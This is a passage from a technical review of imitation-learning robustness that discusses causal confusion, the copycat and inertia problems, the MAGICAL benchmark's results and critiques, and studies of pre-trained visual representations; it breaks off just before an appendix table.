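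Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a more specific failure in policies they trained in the CARLA driving simulator on a camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command. A car that has stopped, for example at a red light, nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so low speed predicts not accelerating. Some of the trained cars stopped and then failed to start again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an instance if the car did not try to use the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

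The share of episodes that failed in this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best overall results came from 10 hours of driving, not 50 or 100. The extra hours contained mostly the same common situations. Two policies that differed only in their random seed also behaved differently, with one tending to run into other vehicles and the other tending to stop when there was no danger.

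Hiding the speed is a poor solution because a driver needs it to know when to brake. Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, so that its encoder would learn visual signs of motion. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving (2021)* adds that a remedy for inertia can cause collisions if it works by speeding the car up, so a test should count both inertia and collisions.

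In the same experiments, the policies also reacted better to other vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data, although a car should avoid colliding with a vehicle of any colour.

### Copying past actions

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that all of de Haan and colleagues' experiments used one kind of cue, the previous action. They call the resulting failure the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the previous action can be inferred from the policy's observations. Two consecutive observations are often enough to infer it, so the problem can arise without a deliberately added cue.

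Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots from Gym. The policies saw joint positions but not velocities, so two observations were more useful than one. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. On Hopper, its error was $8.60 \times 10^{-3}$ for the expert's actions but only $1.07 \times 10^{-3}$ for the cloned policy's. The cloned policy was more predictable than the expert on all six robots, and the larger the difference, the lower its reward tended to be. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move. However, a robot that has fallen over may also act predictably, so copying could be a symptom of failure as well as its cause.

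A stronger test is to remove the information and see whether the robot improves. Wen and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the encoder's output $e_t$, while the encoder learned to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs, because the right action is usually similar to the last one. They therefore gave the adversary the correct current action $a_t$ too. The encoder then tries to maximise

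$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when the current one is known. This penalises only the information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ does not already contain. The full method also includes an information bottleneck, which limits how much the encoder can pass on about anything. The table gives mean rewards.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the full method | Expert |
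|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Adding a second observation improved performance in five of the six tasks, even without the remedy. It let the policy infer velocity but also made copying possible, and in those five tasks the benefit outweighed the harm. The improvement from the full method also wasn't all due to the adversary, since the information bottleneck alone scored 1,260 on HalfCheetah, about the same as the full method.

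Held-out error was also misleading on Hopper. With the adversary but no bottleneck, the policy had about ten times the error of plain cloning on held-out demonstrations, but its reward was higher (683 versus 293).

Wen and colleagues also ran the mask search of de Haan and colleagues, allowing it 100 interactions with the environment. The search could not handle the many inputs of Ant and Humanoid, and on the other four robots its mean reward was below that of plain cloning with two observations. They attribute this to a failure to learn disentangled features. They also report that their own method brought no significant improvement in experiments with images, a limitation that matters more for visual robustness.

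### Hiding whole objects

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning (2021)* returns to images and proposes a method called OREO. It begins with a cue that is already part of Pong, the score at the top of the screen. A policy trained on the normal game played poorly whether or not the score was visible at test, while a policy trained with the score covered played well in both cases. The score had therefore interfered with learning, which is further evidence that causal confusion can occur without a planted cue.

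OREO first trains a network to describe each image as a grid of codes from a list of 512. Similar-looking things, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO drops each code at random with a probability of 0.5, without trying to find out which objects matter, and hides every part of the image with that code. A policy that relied only on the score would often have to act without seeing it, so it has to learn to use the other objects too.

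The OREO paper tests its method on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the frame. The policy sees one frame at a time. Scores are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is human play.

| Method | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 44.1% | 73.2% |
| Mask-conditioned policy, without trial episodes | 36.2% | 71.7% |
| Dropout (hides random units) | 47.4% | 79.0% |
| DropBlock (hides random patches) | 49.8% | 91.7% |
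| OREO | 51.2% | 105.6% |

OREO scored higher than behavioural cloning in 25 of the 27 games, including Pong, where the score rose from 3.2 to 14.2. But its median is only slightly above that of DropBlock, which uses no information about objects, so a few games probably account for much of the difference between their means. The comparison is unfair to the mask-conditioned policy, which was designed to be followed by a search. And because every game in the table includes the cue, the scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from resisting the cue and how much from regularisation in general.

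OREO hides objects at random, so it treats the ball, which matters for play, the same as the score, which doesn't. *GABRIL (2025)* guides the policy's attention with records of where a human looked, which supply some of the information that ordinary demonstrations lack. Combining the two methods works better than using OREO alone.

### What recent work has found

The copycat problem still affects how researchers design robot policies. According to *BPP (2026)*, most high-performing policies use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often worsens performance. BPP instead uses a vision-language model to select a few meaningful moments from the past. Readings of a robot's own joint positions can cause a similar problem. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models (2026)* cites work suggesting that policies rely on this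 easy signal during transitions between movements and make too little use of the camera.

Searching over masks has become harder as encoders have grown. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion (2025)* applies masks inside a transformer policy, without disentangled features. Its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, so trying every mask is infeasible. With no features masked, the policy succeeded only 2% of the time. This suggests severe causal confusion, though the researchers suspect that the policy was also trained too little with all its features visible.

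In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) studied a misleading cue that arises from something hidden. They put a four-legged robot with a compass in a maze with an unseen wind. The compass reading depends on both the robot's direction and the wind, and in the demonstrations it correlates with the expert's turns. When the wind changed at test, methods that used every input almost never succeeded. Behavioural cloning without the compass reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% with a humanoid robot, because small errors still accumulated. The paper's own methods, which also practise in the environment, averaged 90%. All the methods that ignored the compass relied on a diagram of causes and effects, so the experiment does not show that a learner could identify the bad cue by itself.

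*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats causal confusion and the copycat problem as special cases of such hidden influences. It uses past observations to help separate the expert's intention from the noise. For example, if the effect of a gust of wind lasts at most $k$ steps, observations from $k$ steps ago are free of the current gust. The method requires an upper limit on $k$ and assumes that the noise is added to the expert's action.

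Removing a doubtful input can also be a mistake. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider experts who respond to something, such as a patient's condition or a road's grip, that the learner sees only through a noisy measurement. If the measurement process changes after training, a cloned policy can be biased whether it uses the measurement or ignores it, and more demonstrations do not remove the bias.

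*CofactVLA (2026)* uses "causal confusion" more broadly, applying it to vision-language-action models that follow a prominent object or a familiar layout instead of the written instruction. In this usage, the misleading cue does not have to be caused by the demonstrator's actions.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies (2026)* plants a purely visual cue in a real-robot experiment. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. The policy succeeded 44% of the time with the white background, which usually accompanied horizontal pulls in the demonstrations. It often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, making that book fall. After the researchers identified the demonstrations behind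 these failures and rebalanced the training set, success rose to 84%.

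## MAGICAL: one demonstration setting, seven kinds of test

The causal confusion experiments each examined a cue that the researchers already suspected. MAGICAL, which Toyer and colleagues released in 2020, varies many parts of the scene, mostly with one kind of change at a time, and measures which changes a policy can handle. For each task, a person records every demonstration in one fixed scene. Researchers then test the trained policy on up to seven variants of that scene.

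### A small world of blocks

Every MAGICAL task takes place in a flat, square workspace seen from above. A robot with a gripper drives around and pushes blocks, which come in four shapes (square, pentagon, star and circle) and four colours (red, green, blue and yellow). The workspace also has goal regions, coloured rectangles that the robot can drive over but not move.

The robot chooses one of 18 actions eight times a second. Each action combines a gripper command (close or release), a drive command (forward, back or stop) and a steering command (left, right or straight). The policy receives the four most recent 96-by-96-pixel images, which cover about half a second. By default, the view is egocentric, meaning it moves and turns with the robot.

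The table lists the eight tasks. The last two columns show whether colour and shape are relevant factors.

| Task | Goal | Steps | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push the only block from the bottom right corner to the top left | 80 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the only goal region and stay there | 40 | irrelevant | no blocks |
| MatchRegions | Push all blocks of the goal region's colour into it, and no others | 120 | relevant | irrelevant |
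| MakeLine | Arrange all blocks in a line | 180 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| FindDupe | Find a block with the same shape and colour as the one in the goal region, and push it in | 100 | relevant | relevant |
| FixColour | Push out the one block whose colour differs from that of its region | 60 | relevant | irrelevant |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into groups by colour | 320 | relevant | irrelevant |
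| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into groups by shape | 320 | irrelevant | relevant |

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) released the code for Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL) with 25 recorded demonstrations of each task.

### Tasks and variants, formally

Toyer and colleagues define a task $\mathcal{T}$ and a variant $v$ as

$$\mathcal{T} = (S, v^D, \mathcal{V}), \qquad v = (p_0, p_\rho, H).$$

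$S$ is the scoring function, $v^D$ is the demonstration variant and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of test variants. Within each variant, $p_0$ is a distribution over starting scenes, $p_\rho$ is a distribution over physical properties that the agent cannot see, such as friction, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. A variant contains no reward, so the learner has to work out the goal from the demonstrations.

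The scoring function takes a trajectory $\tau$, the full sequence of states and actions, and returns a number from 0 to 1. An agent that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect demonstrator scores 1. In practice, the score in all eight tasks depends on where things are at the end. MoveToRegion and FixColour give either 0 or 1, while the others give partial credit. In MakeLine, for example, the score is 1 if every block is in the line, 0.5 if exactly one is out of place and 0 otherwise.

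These are the seven test variants:

| Variant | What changes | Tasks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Positions and angles, by up to 5% of the possible range | none |
| Layout | Positions and angles, completely at random | MoveToCorner |
| Colour | Colours of blocks and goal regions | none |
| Shape | Shapes of blocks | MoveToRegion |
| CountPlus | Number of blocks, along with their positions, colours and shapes | MoveToCorner, MoveToRegion |
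| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength, slightly | none |
| All | Everything that the task allows | none |

### One variant, two kinds of mistake

The Colour variant tests opposite abilities in MoveToCorner and MatchRegions. In MoveToCorner, a policy should do the same thing whatever colour the block is. In MatchRegions, it has to compare the colour of each block with that of the goal region, and the score is

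$$S(\tau) = \frac{|T \cap R|}{|T|} \times \left(1 - \frac{|D \cap R|}{|R|}\right),$$

where $T$ is the set of blocks that match the region, $D$ is the set of blocks that do not, and $R$ is the set of blocks that end up inside it. The first factor penalises missing blocks and the second penalises wrong ones.

Suppose the demonstrations of both tasks showed the robot pushing red blocks. In the MoveToCorner test scene, the block is blue. In the MatchRegions test scene, the goal region is blue and there are two blue blocks, two red ones and a green one. The table shows the score each of four rules would get.

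| Rule | MoveToCorner | MatchRegions |
|---|---|---|
| Push red blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Push every block | 1 | 0.4 |
| Repeat the demonstrated motion | 1 | depends on which blocks are now in its path |
| Push the blocks that match the region | no region to match | 1 |

A policy tied to one colour fails both tests, while one that ignores colour passes the first and fails the second. A researcher who used only MoveToCorner would therefore mistake the policy that ignores colour for a robust one. That policy scores 0.4 in MatchRegions, the product of $2/2$ and $1 - 3/5$. A middling score there may therefore come from a policy that ignores colour, and Toyer and colleagues report no baseline for such a policy.

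In MAGICAL, the behavioural cloning policy scored 0.98 on MoveToCorner in the original scene and 0.96 with new colours. Its score on MatchRegions fell from 0.77 to 0.42. GAIL's score fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on MoveToCorner and from 0.94 to 0.31 on MatchRegions.

### What happened when the scene changed

Toyer and colleagues trained each method five times on each task, each time with a different random seed and 10 of the 25 demonstrations. They then ran every trained policy 100 times on each variant. Each cell below gives the mean score for behavioural cloning, then GAIL.

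| Task | Original scene | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.91 | – | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.40 | – |
| MatchRegions | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.92 | 0.07 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.93 |
| MakeLine | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.27 |
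| FindDupe | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.97 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
| FixColour | 0.62 / 0.99 | 0.45 / 0.84 | 0.18 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
| ClusterColour | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.08 |
| ClusterShape | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

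The means for Layout and Shape each leave out one of the easiest tasks, so they are not quite comparable with the mean for the original scene. On the tasks that have each variant, behavioural cloning kept 24% of its original score for Layout, 61% for Colour and 87% for Shape. GAIL kept about a third for Layout, 38% for Colour and 87% for Shape, so recolouring the scene hurt it almost as much as rearranging it.

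The other three variants are less informative. Dynamics makes small changes to friction and motor strength, which had little effect on scores. Behavioural cloning averaged 0.61 and GAIL averaged 0.70. On CountPlus, both methods averaged below 0.1. But CountPlus also moves the blocks, and that alone made most policies fail, so the result does not show whether they could handle a different number of blocks. The same problem affects All, except in MoveToCorner, where the block always starts near the same corner.

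The Layout test changes a relevant factor, so a policy that fails it has failed to respond to that change. Toyer and colleagues found that some policies made the same movement wherever things were. In FixColour, the robot drove in a similar forward arc regardless of where it started. In MoveToCorner and FindDupe, it sometimes drove past the side of a block that had shifted slightly.

The Colour column covers four tasks where colour is irrelevant (MoveToCorner, MoveToRegion, MakeLine and ClusterShape) and four where it is relevant. On the first four, a policy that ignored colour would have kept its full original score, but behavioural cloning kept 72% and GAIL kept 50%, so both methods depended on colour when they should have ignored it. On the other four, behavioural cloning kept 50% and GAIL kept 26%, so both mostly failed to adapt when relevant colours changed. Policies faced with a new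 colour often froze or moved in the wrong direction.

Among the tasks where colour is irrelevant, ClusterShape had the largest proportional drop in score, from 0.35 to 0.06 for behavioural cloning and from 0.44 to 0.02 for GAIL. Its demonstrations contain blocks of different colours, but each block has the same colour and starting place in every recording, so a policy could identify blocks by colour or position and never compare their shapes. The test is therefore closer to a correlation shift than to the diversity shift in MoveToCorner, where the new colours are absent from the demonstrations.

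Both methods scored much better when only shape changed, keeping about 95% of their original score in the five tasks where shape is irrelevant. But the Shape variant leaves every block where it was, so a policy that has memorised a movement also passes. GAIL's 0.97 on FixColour with new shapes is weak evidence that it had learned to ignore shape, because the robot tended to drive the same arc whatever the scene looked like.

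FindDupe raises a similar doubt. The robot has to find a block with the same shape and colour as the one in the goal region, and GAIL still scored 0.95 when the shapes changed. If only one other block has the right colour, the robot can find it by colour alone. ClusterShape is a stricter test of whether a policy responds to shape, and both methods scored 0.01 on it.

Low scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a policy could succeed by chance. If FixColour has four goal regions and the odd block is equally likely to be in any of them, a policy that always clears the same region would succeed a quarter of the time, which is what GAIL scored with new colours. In MakeLine, some policies scored higher on random layouts than in the original scene. For example, GAIL trained on all eight tasks at once scored 0.02 in the original scene but 0.06 on Layout, presumably because some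 random layouts are nearly lines already.

### Augmentation

Toyer and colleagues also tested three common ways of improving generalisation. The table shows mean scores after making one change at a time to the standard set-up. The standard set-up uses an egocentric view, augmented images and a separate network for each task.

| Method | Original scene | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
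| BC, standard | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BC, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC, multi-task | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL, standard | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, fixed view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GAIL, multi-task | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

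The augmentations shift each training image by up to 5% of its width and height, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, change its colours slightly and add noise. For behavioural cloning, nearly all the benefit came from shifting and rotating. In FindDupe, the Jitter score was 0.76 with all the augmentations and 0.38 with none. The mean score on Layout barely changed. Training on images shifted by up to 5% made the policy more tolerant of objects that had moved by up to 5%, but not much more tolerant of larger movements.

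Changing the colours did not help much with new colours, even in tasks where colour is irrelevant. However, the change rotated the hues by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, whereas four evenly spaced hues are 90 degrees apart. The result therefore does not show that stronger recolouring would fail, and Toyer and colleagues do not report testing it. A larger rotation would not have changed any of the eight goals, which depend at most on which colours are the same. Even in MatchRegions, a block and a region that matched before would still match, because the same rotation applies to every pixel in the image.

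Image augmentation sometimes lowered scores. In MoveToRegion with new colours, behavioural cloning scored 0.60 when trained with augmentation and 0.75 without it, while GAIL scored 0.40 and 0.56. The results varied considerably between seeds, so the difference is less certain for behavioural cloning.

### Egocentric and allocentric views

When objects had moved, the egocentric view led to better results than the allocentric view, even though the allocentric view shows the whole workspace from a fixed position and the egocentric one often leaves part of it out of sight. On the Layout variant of MoveToRegion, behavioural cloning scored 0.48 with the egocentric view and 0.09 with the allocentric one, and GAIL scored 0.71 and 0.08.

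The robot's behaviour suggests why. With the egocentric view, it tended to turn in one direction until the goal region was in the centre of the image and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. With the allocentric view, it often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner when the region had moved.

For colour, the effect was the reverse. When the region in MoveToRegion was recoloured, GAIL scored 0.40 with the egocentric view and 0.95 with the allocentric one. In FindDupe the scores were 0.23 and 0.50. Toyer and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, but a plausible explanation is that with a fixed camera, the robot can learn to drive to a certain place in the image without looking for the region. Recolouring the region then makes no difference (0.95), but moving it causes the policy to fail (0.08). A policy that steers by the region has to recognise it, and may do so by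 its colour.

If this is right, the fixed-view policy scored well on the Colour variant because it had not learned to use the region. A reader can detect this by comparing the policy's Colour and Layout scores, but not from the Colour score alone.

### Training on all eight tasks at once

Multi-task training made no difference or did harm in most cases, even though seeing the colours and shapes of all eight tasks could help a network generalise. The tasks shared every layer except the last. With new colours, behavioural cloning's score fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on MoveToCorner, from 0.42 to 0.32 on MatchRegions and from 0.60 to 0.31 on FindDupe. On FixColour, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.76 in the original scene and from 0.45 to 0.61 in the Jitter test.

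Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell the tasks apart. If so, the extra tasks created a new shortcut by making colour more useful in training. Seeing more colours would then not help, because each task still used the same colours in all its demonstrations.

With multi-task training, GAIL's score fell even in the original scene, from 0.99 to 0.31 on MoveToCorner and from 0.94 to 0.19 on MatchRegions. Too little training may explain part of this. The multi-task runs used the same settings as the single-task ones but split each batch equally among the tasks, so each task received about an eighth as much training. In an early single-task run with half the usual number of steps, GAIL scored only 0.43 on MoveToCorner. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of whether data from other tasks can help GAIL.

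### Does one scene determine the goal?

Toyer and colleagues write that they chose scenes that rule out obvious misinterpretations, such as thinking colour matters when it does not. In ClusterShape, for example, the demonstrator puts blocks of different colours in the same group, which would make no sense if the goal were to sort by colour. The demonstrators also varied their strategy. In ClusterColour, they did not always put the groups in the same places, so a learner can see that the exact place is unimportant.

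MoveToCorner offers no such clue because, as in the red-square example, its one block never changes colour. MatchRegions also lacks one. If the goal region is red in every recording, "push the red blocks into it" explains the demonstrations as well as "push the matching blocks into it", and a person would reject the first rule only because it seems less natural.

The researchers did notice a similar ambiguity about position. They left Layout out of MoveToCorner because, if the block started somewhere else, it would be unclear whether it belonged in the top left corner or on the opposite side of the workspace. They kept Colour, although strictly speaking the recordings don't settle whether colour matters either. Their choice of variants depends on what a person would find ambiguous.

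"The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation" says that its problem can be seen as ordinary generalisation from a single sample of a distribution over all possible variants. A single sample contains no information about which factors vary between samples. A low score on MoveToCorner with new colours therefore shows that the network's inductive biases differ from a person's, not that it missed information in the demonstrations.

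Toyer and colleagues report no test of whether people can infer the goals. They recorded the demonstrations themselves, already knowing the tasks. As evidence about people in general, they cite a study in which 14-month-old infants imitated actions on objects even when the object's colour or shape, or the look of the room, had changed. The study supports the idea that people readily ignore such changes, but it does not show that a stranger could work out these eight goals from ten recordings.

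Such a test would be easy to run because the code that Toyer and colleagues released lets a person drive the robot with the arrow keys and close the gripper with the space bar. Volunteers could watch the demonstrations and then attempt the test variants, and their scores would provide a human baseline for each task. A variant that most people failed would be a poor test of whether a machine had understood the demonstrator.

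### The reviewers' objections

The NeurIPS reviewers of Toyer and colleagues' paper agreed that the field needed better benchmarks, but had several objections to MAGICAL. The first reviewer pointed out that behavioural cloning and GAIL assume that the test setting works the same way as the training setting, so they naturally fail when it does not. The researchers accepted the distinction and adopted the term "robust imitation learning" for what MAGICAL tests. The reviewer's point makes the low scores less surprising, but they still show which changes lower performance the most.

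The same reviewer objected to the noise. GAIL's mean score in the original scene, for example, is 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The researchers replied that most of this spread comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. The per-task results support this, since the standard deviation of GAIL's score in the original scene was 0.05 or less across seeds on every task except MakeLine, where it was 0.19. But some of the modified versions were still very noisy. GAIL without augmentation scored 0.56 on MoveToCorner with a standard deviation of 0.36, so five seeds are too few to draw firm conclusions from that result.

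The reviewer also worried about computing time. A GAIL run took about 10 hours on average and a behavioural cloning run about half an hour, often with many runs sharing a machine. Eight tasks with five seeds each therefore require about 400 hours of total running time for GAIL and about 20 for behavioural cloning.

Another objection was that a benchmark should rank algorithms in a reasonable order, and that two methods were too few to show this, so the researchers added two more. WGAIL-GP, a version of GAIL with a different training objective, averaged 0.42 in the original scene and 0.10 with new colours. Apprenticeship learning, which is designed to match the average features of the demonstrations, scored about zero in the original scene of every task except MoveToRegion, where it reached 0.51. The researchers also argued that there was no reason to expect a particular order, because most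 imitation methods are not designed to generalise in this way.

The two new methods did badly even in the original scene, so their low scores elsewhere show little about robustness. The results for the two main methods are more useful because they show that the ranking depends on the type of change, which a single overall score would hide. GAIL had the higher mean on Jitter, Layout and Shape, while behavioural cloning had the higher mean on Colour.

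Another reviewer called the tasks very artificial and doubted that success on them would carry over to household robots. The reviewer also thought that new tasks should be unsolvable by existing methods, and that it might be better to adapt existing benchmarks, for example by adding colour changes to Gym. The researchers replied that only the demonstration setting was meant to be easy, and that the test variants were hard. They also argued that running forward is too simple a goal to support many different variants. Both answers are good, but neither addresses whether results from a flat world of coloured blocks apply to real robots.

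A third reviewer noted that MAGICAL does not suit methods such as DAgger, which ask the demonstrator for more information during training. Asking is one of the natural ways to resolve an ambiguous demonstration. The meta-reviewer judged that Toyer and colleagues' replies had settled some of the major concerns, and two reviewers raised their scores.

### Later use of the benchmark

Few researchers seem to have run new methods on MAGICAL's own test variants. The latest published results appear to be in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022), which used three of the tasks to test whether learned image representations help behavioural cloning and GAIL. A later section covers these results.

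More of the later work uses a derivative, X-MAGICAL, which *XIRL* (2021) introduced. In X-MAGICAL, agents with different bodies, such as a gripper or a long stick, sweep three pieces of debris into a goal zone. The long stick can sweep up all three at once, while the gripper has to fetch them one by one, so a learner that watches one body and controls another cannot succeed by copying movements. Like the disabled Ant, X-MAGICAL does not test whether the learner ignores irrelevant visual features. *Learn what matters* (2022) also used X-MAGICAL to transfer a task from one body to another.

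*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) partly returned to the original question by adding a version of X-MAGICAL that also randomises how things look. In some experiments, the method learned a reward from videos in the plain version, then used it to train an agent in the new one.

*Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) also tested a newer network design on the derivative. Its method, which is based on GPT-2, an early large language model, scored 79.0 with the short-stick body, compared with 81.4 for the method from XIRL. But the paper's high-level demonstrations consist of the positions of the agent and the three boxes, so the result doesn't show which visual features a policy would rely on.

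MAGICAL has not become a standard test either. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) found no consensus on which environments to use, and the most common ones it lists are still the standard reinforcement-learning tasks. Gavenski and Rodrigues do not cite MAGICAL in their 2025 paper on Labyrinth.

MAGICAL's findings have been cited more widely than its tasks have been used. *Learning dissection trajectories from expert surgical videos via imitation learning* (2025) cites MAGICAL as showing that existing algorithms fail to generalise beyond the demonstration setting. The algorithms MAGICAL tested used small convolutional networks trained from scratch on ten demonstrations. There appear to be no published MAGICAL results for diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, or for vision-language-action models. The 2020 scores are therefore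 not evidence about what current robot policies can do.

Vision-language-action models would also be hard to test fairly on MAGICAL because they take written instructions. An instruction such as "push the block into the top left corner" would reveal the goal that the learner is meant to infer, so a fair test would have to withhold the instruction or keep it vague. *The Imitator Game* (2026), described in a later section, revisits the question of inferring a demonstrator's intent with more recent policies.

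## Do learned visual representations help?

The policies that Toyer and colleagues tested on MAGICAL had to learn from ten demonstrations both what an image contains and what to do about it. To make this easier, researchers can learn the first part separately, by training the encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers) on an auxiliary objective such as reconstructing the image. Such objectives need no demonstrator, and unlabelled images are much easier to collect than demonstrations. They hope the encoder will keep what matters, such as where the block is, and drop the rest, such as the colour of the wall, so that the policy has fewer irrelevant features to rely on.

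However, an auxiliary objective contains little or no information about the task. For example, an encoder has to keep the colour of the wall to reconstruct an image accurately, because the wall fills many pixels.

### Five auxiliary objectives

Chen and colleagues tested this hypothesis in a study they call EIRLI, after the initials of its title. They compared five objectives:

| Objective | What the encoder learns to do |
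|---|---|
| SimCLR | Give two altered copies of one image similar representations, and copies of different images different ones |
| Temporal contrastive prediction | The same, except that the matching images are frames eight time steps apart |
| Variational autoencoder | Compress an image into a short vector from which a second network can reconstruct it |
| Forward dynamics | Help predict the next image from the current image and the action |
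| Inverse dynamics | Help predict which action the agent took between two consecutive images |

They used each objective in two ways. In pre-training, they trained the encoder on the objective first and then trained the whole policy by behavioural cloning. In joint training, they added the objective to the behavioural cloning loss. They also used pre-trained encoders to initialise GAIL's policy and discriminator.

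The ten tasks came from three suites. Three were from the Control Suite and look the same in training and testing. Four were Procgen games, with 100 levels for training and another 100 for testing. The other three were MoveToCorner, MoveToRegion and MatchRegions from MAGICAL. For these, the policy learned from only five demonstrations, but the encoder could also train on 150,000 time steps of a robot taking random actions in the demonstration scene.

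The most important control was behavioural cloning with data augmentation and no auxiliary objective. Without it, a gain from augmentation could be mistaken for a gain from the objective. The table shows mean scores for this control, for cloning without augmentation, and for the worst and best of the five objectives when used for pre-training. The Procgen scores are for test levels.

| Task | No augmentation | Augmentation | Augmentation and pre-training |
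|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 2.2 | 13.7 | −3.0 to 15.6 |
| Miner | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| CoinRun | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 to 7.0 |
| Jumper | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 to 3.9 |
| cheetah-run | 617 | 690 | 458 to 687 |
| reacher-easy | 452 | 874 | 774 to 907 |
| finger-spin | 940 | 730 | 718 to 751 |
| MatchRegions | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.42 |
| MoveToCorner | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

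Most of the gain came from augmentation, which raised the Fruitbot score from 2.2 to 13.7 and the MatchRegions score from 0.28 to 0.43. No representation-learning objective consistently improved the scores further, and some made them worse. For example, pre-training on forward dynamics lowered the Fruitbot score to −3.0.

But augmentation also lowered the score in three tasks, most of all in finger-spin, from 940 to 730. Chen and colleagues suggest that shifting the images didn't help there because the relevant objects never change position, and that rotating them hurt performance because the correct action depends on the finger's angle. Training on rotated images encourages the agent to ignore that angle. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) warns that learned representations may also lose information needed for control if they are made invariant to the wrong features.

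Some of the few gains from pre-training may also be due to chance. The paper's full table compares five objectives with the augmented baseline in 14 rows, because it lists each Procgen game twice, for training and test levels. Each of the 70 comparisons uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple comparisons. If no objective had any effect, about 3.5 comparisons would still be significant by chance. The table marks nine as significant. Five of those are in MoveToRegion, where every objective helped, and the other four are about as many as chance would produce.

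Joint training had a clearer benefit in the Control Suite, where 11 of 15 comparisons were significant, though the gains were small (the cheetah-run score rose from 690 to at most 724). Elsewhere it often lowered scores. All five objectives reduced the Fruitbot test score, and temporal contrastive prediction reduced the MatchRegions score from 0.43 to 0.01. A researcher using only the Control Suite would have concluded that auxiliary objectives generally help.

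For GAIL, Chen and colleagues augmented only the discriminator's images. On finger-spin, GAIL scored 868 with this augmentation and 0 without it. Pre-training rarely changed GAIL's results. The main exception was CoinRun, where the two dynamics objectives raised the test score from 3.4 to about 6.

### What the MAGICAL averages hide

EIRLI's MAGICAL scores are averages over the demonstration scene and every test variant of the task. They therefore mix tests of invariance and responsiveness with results from the original scene. The appendix gives separate scores, and these are more favourable to pre-training:

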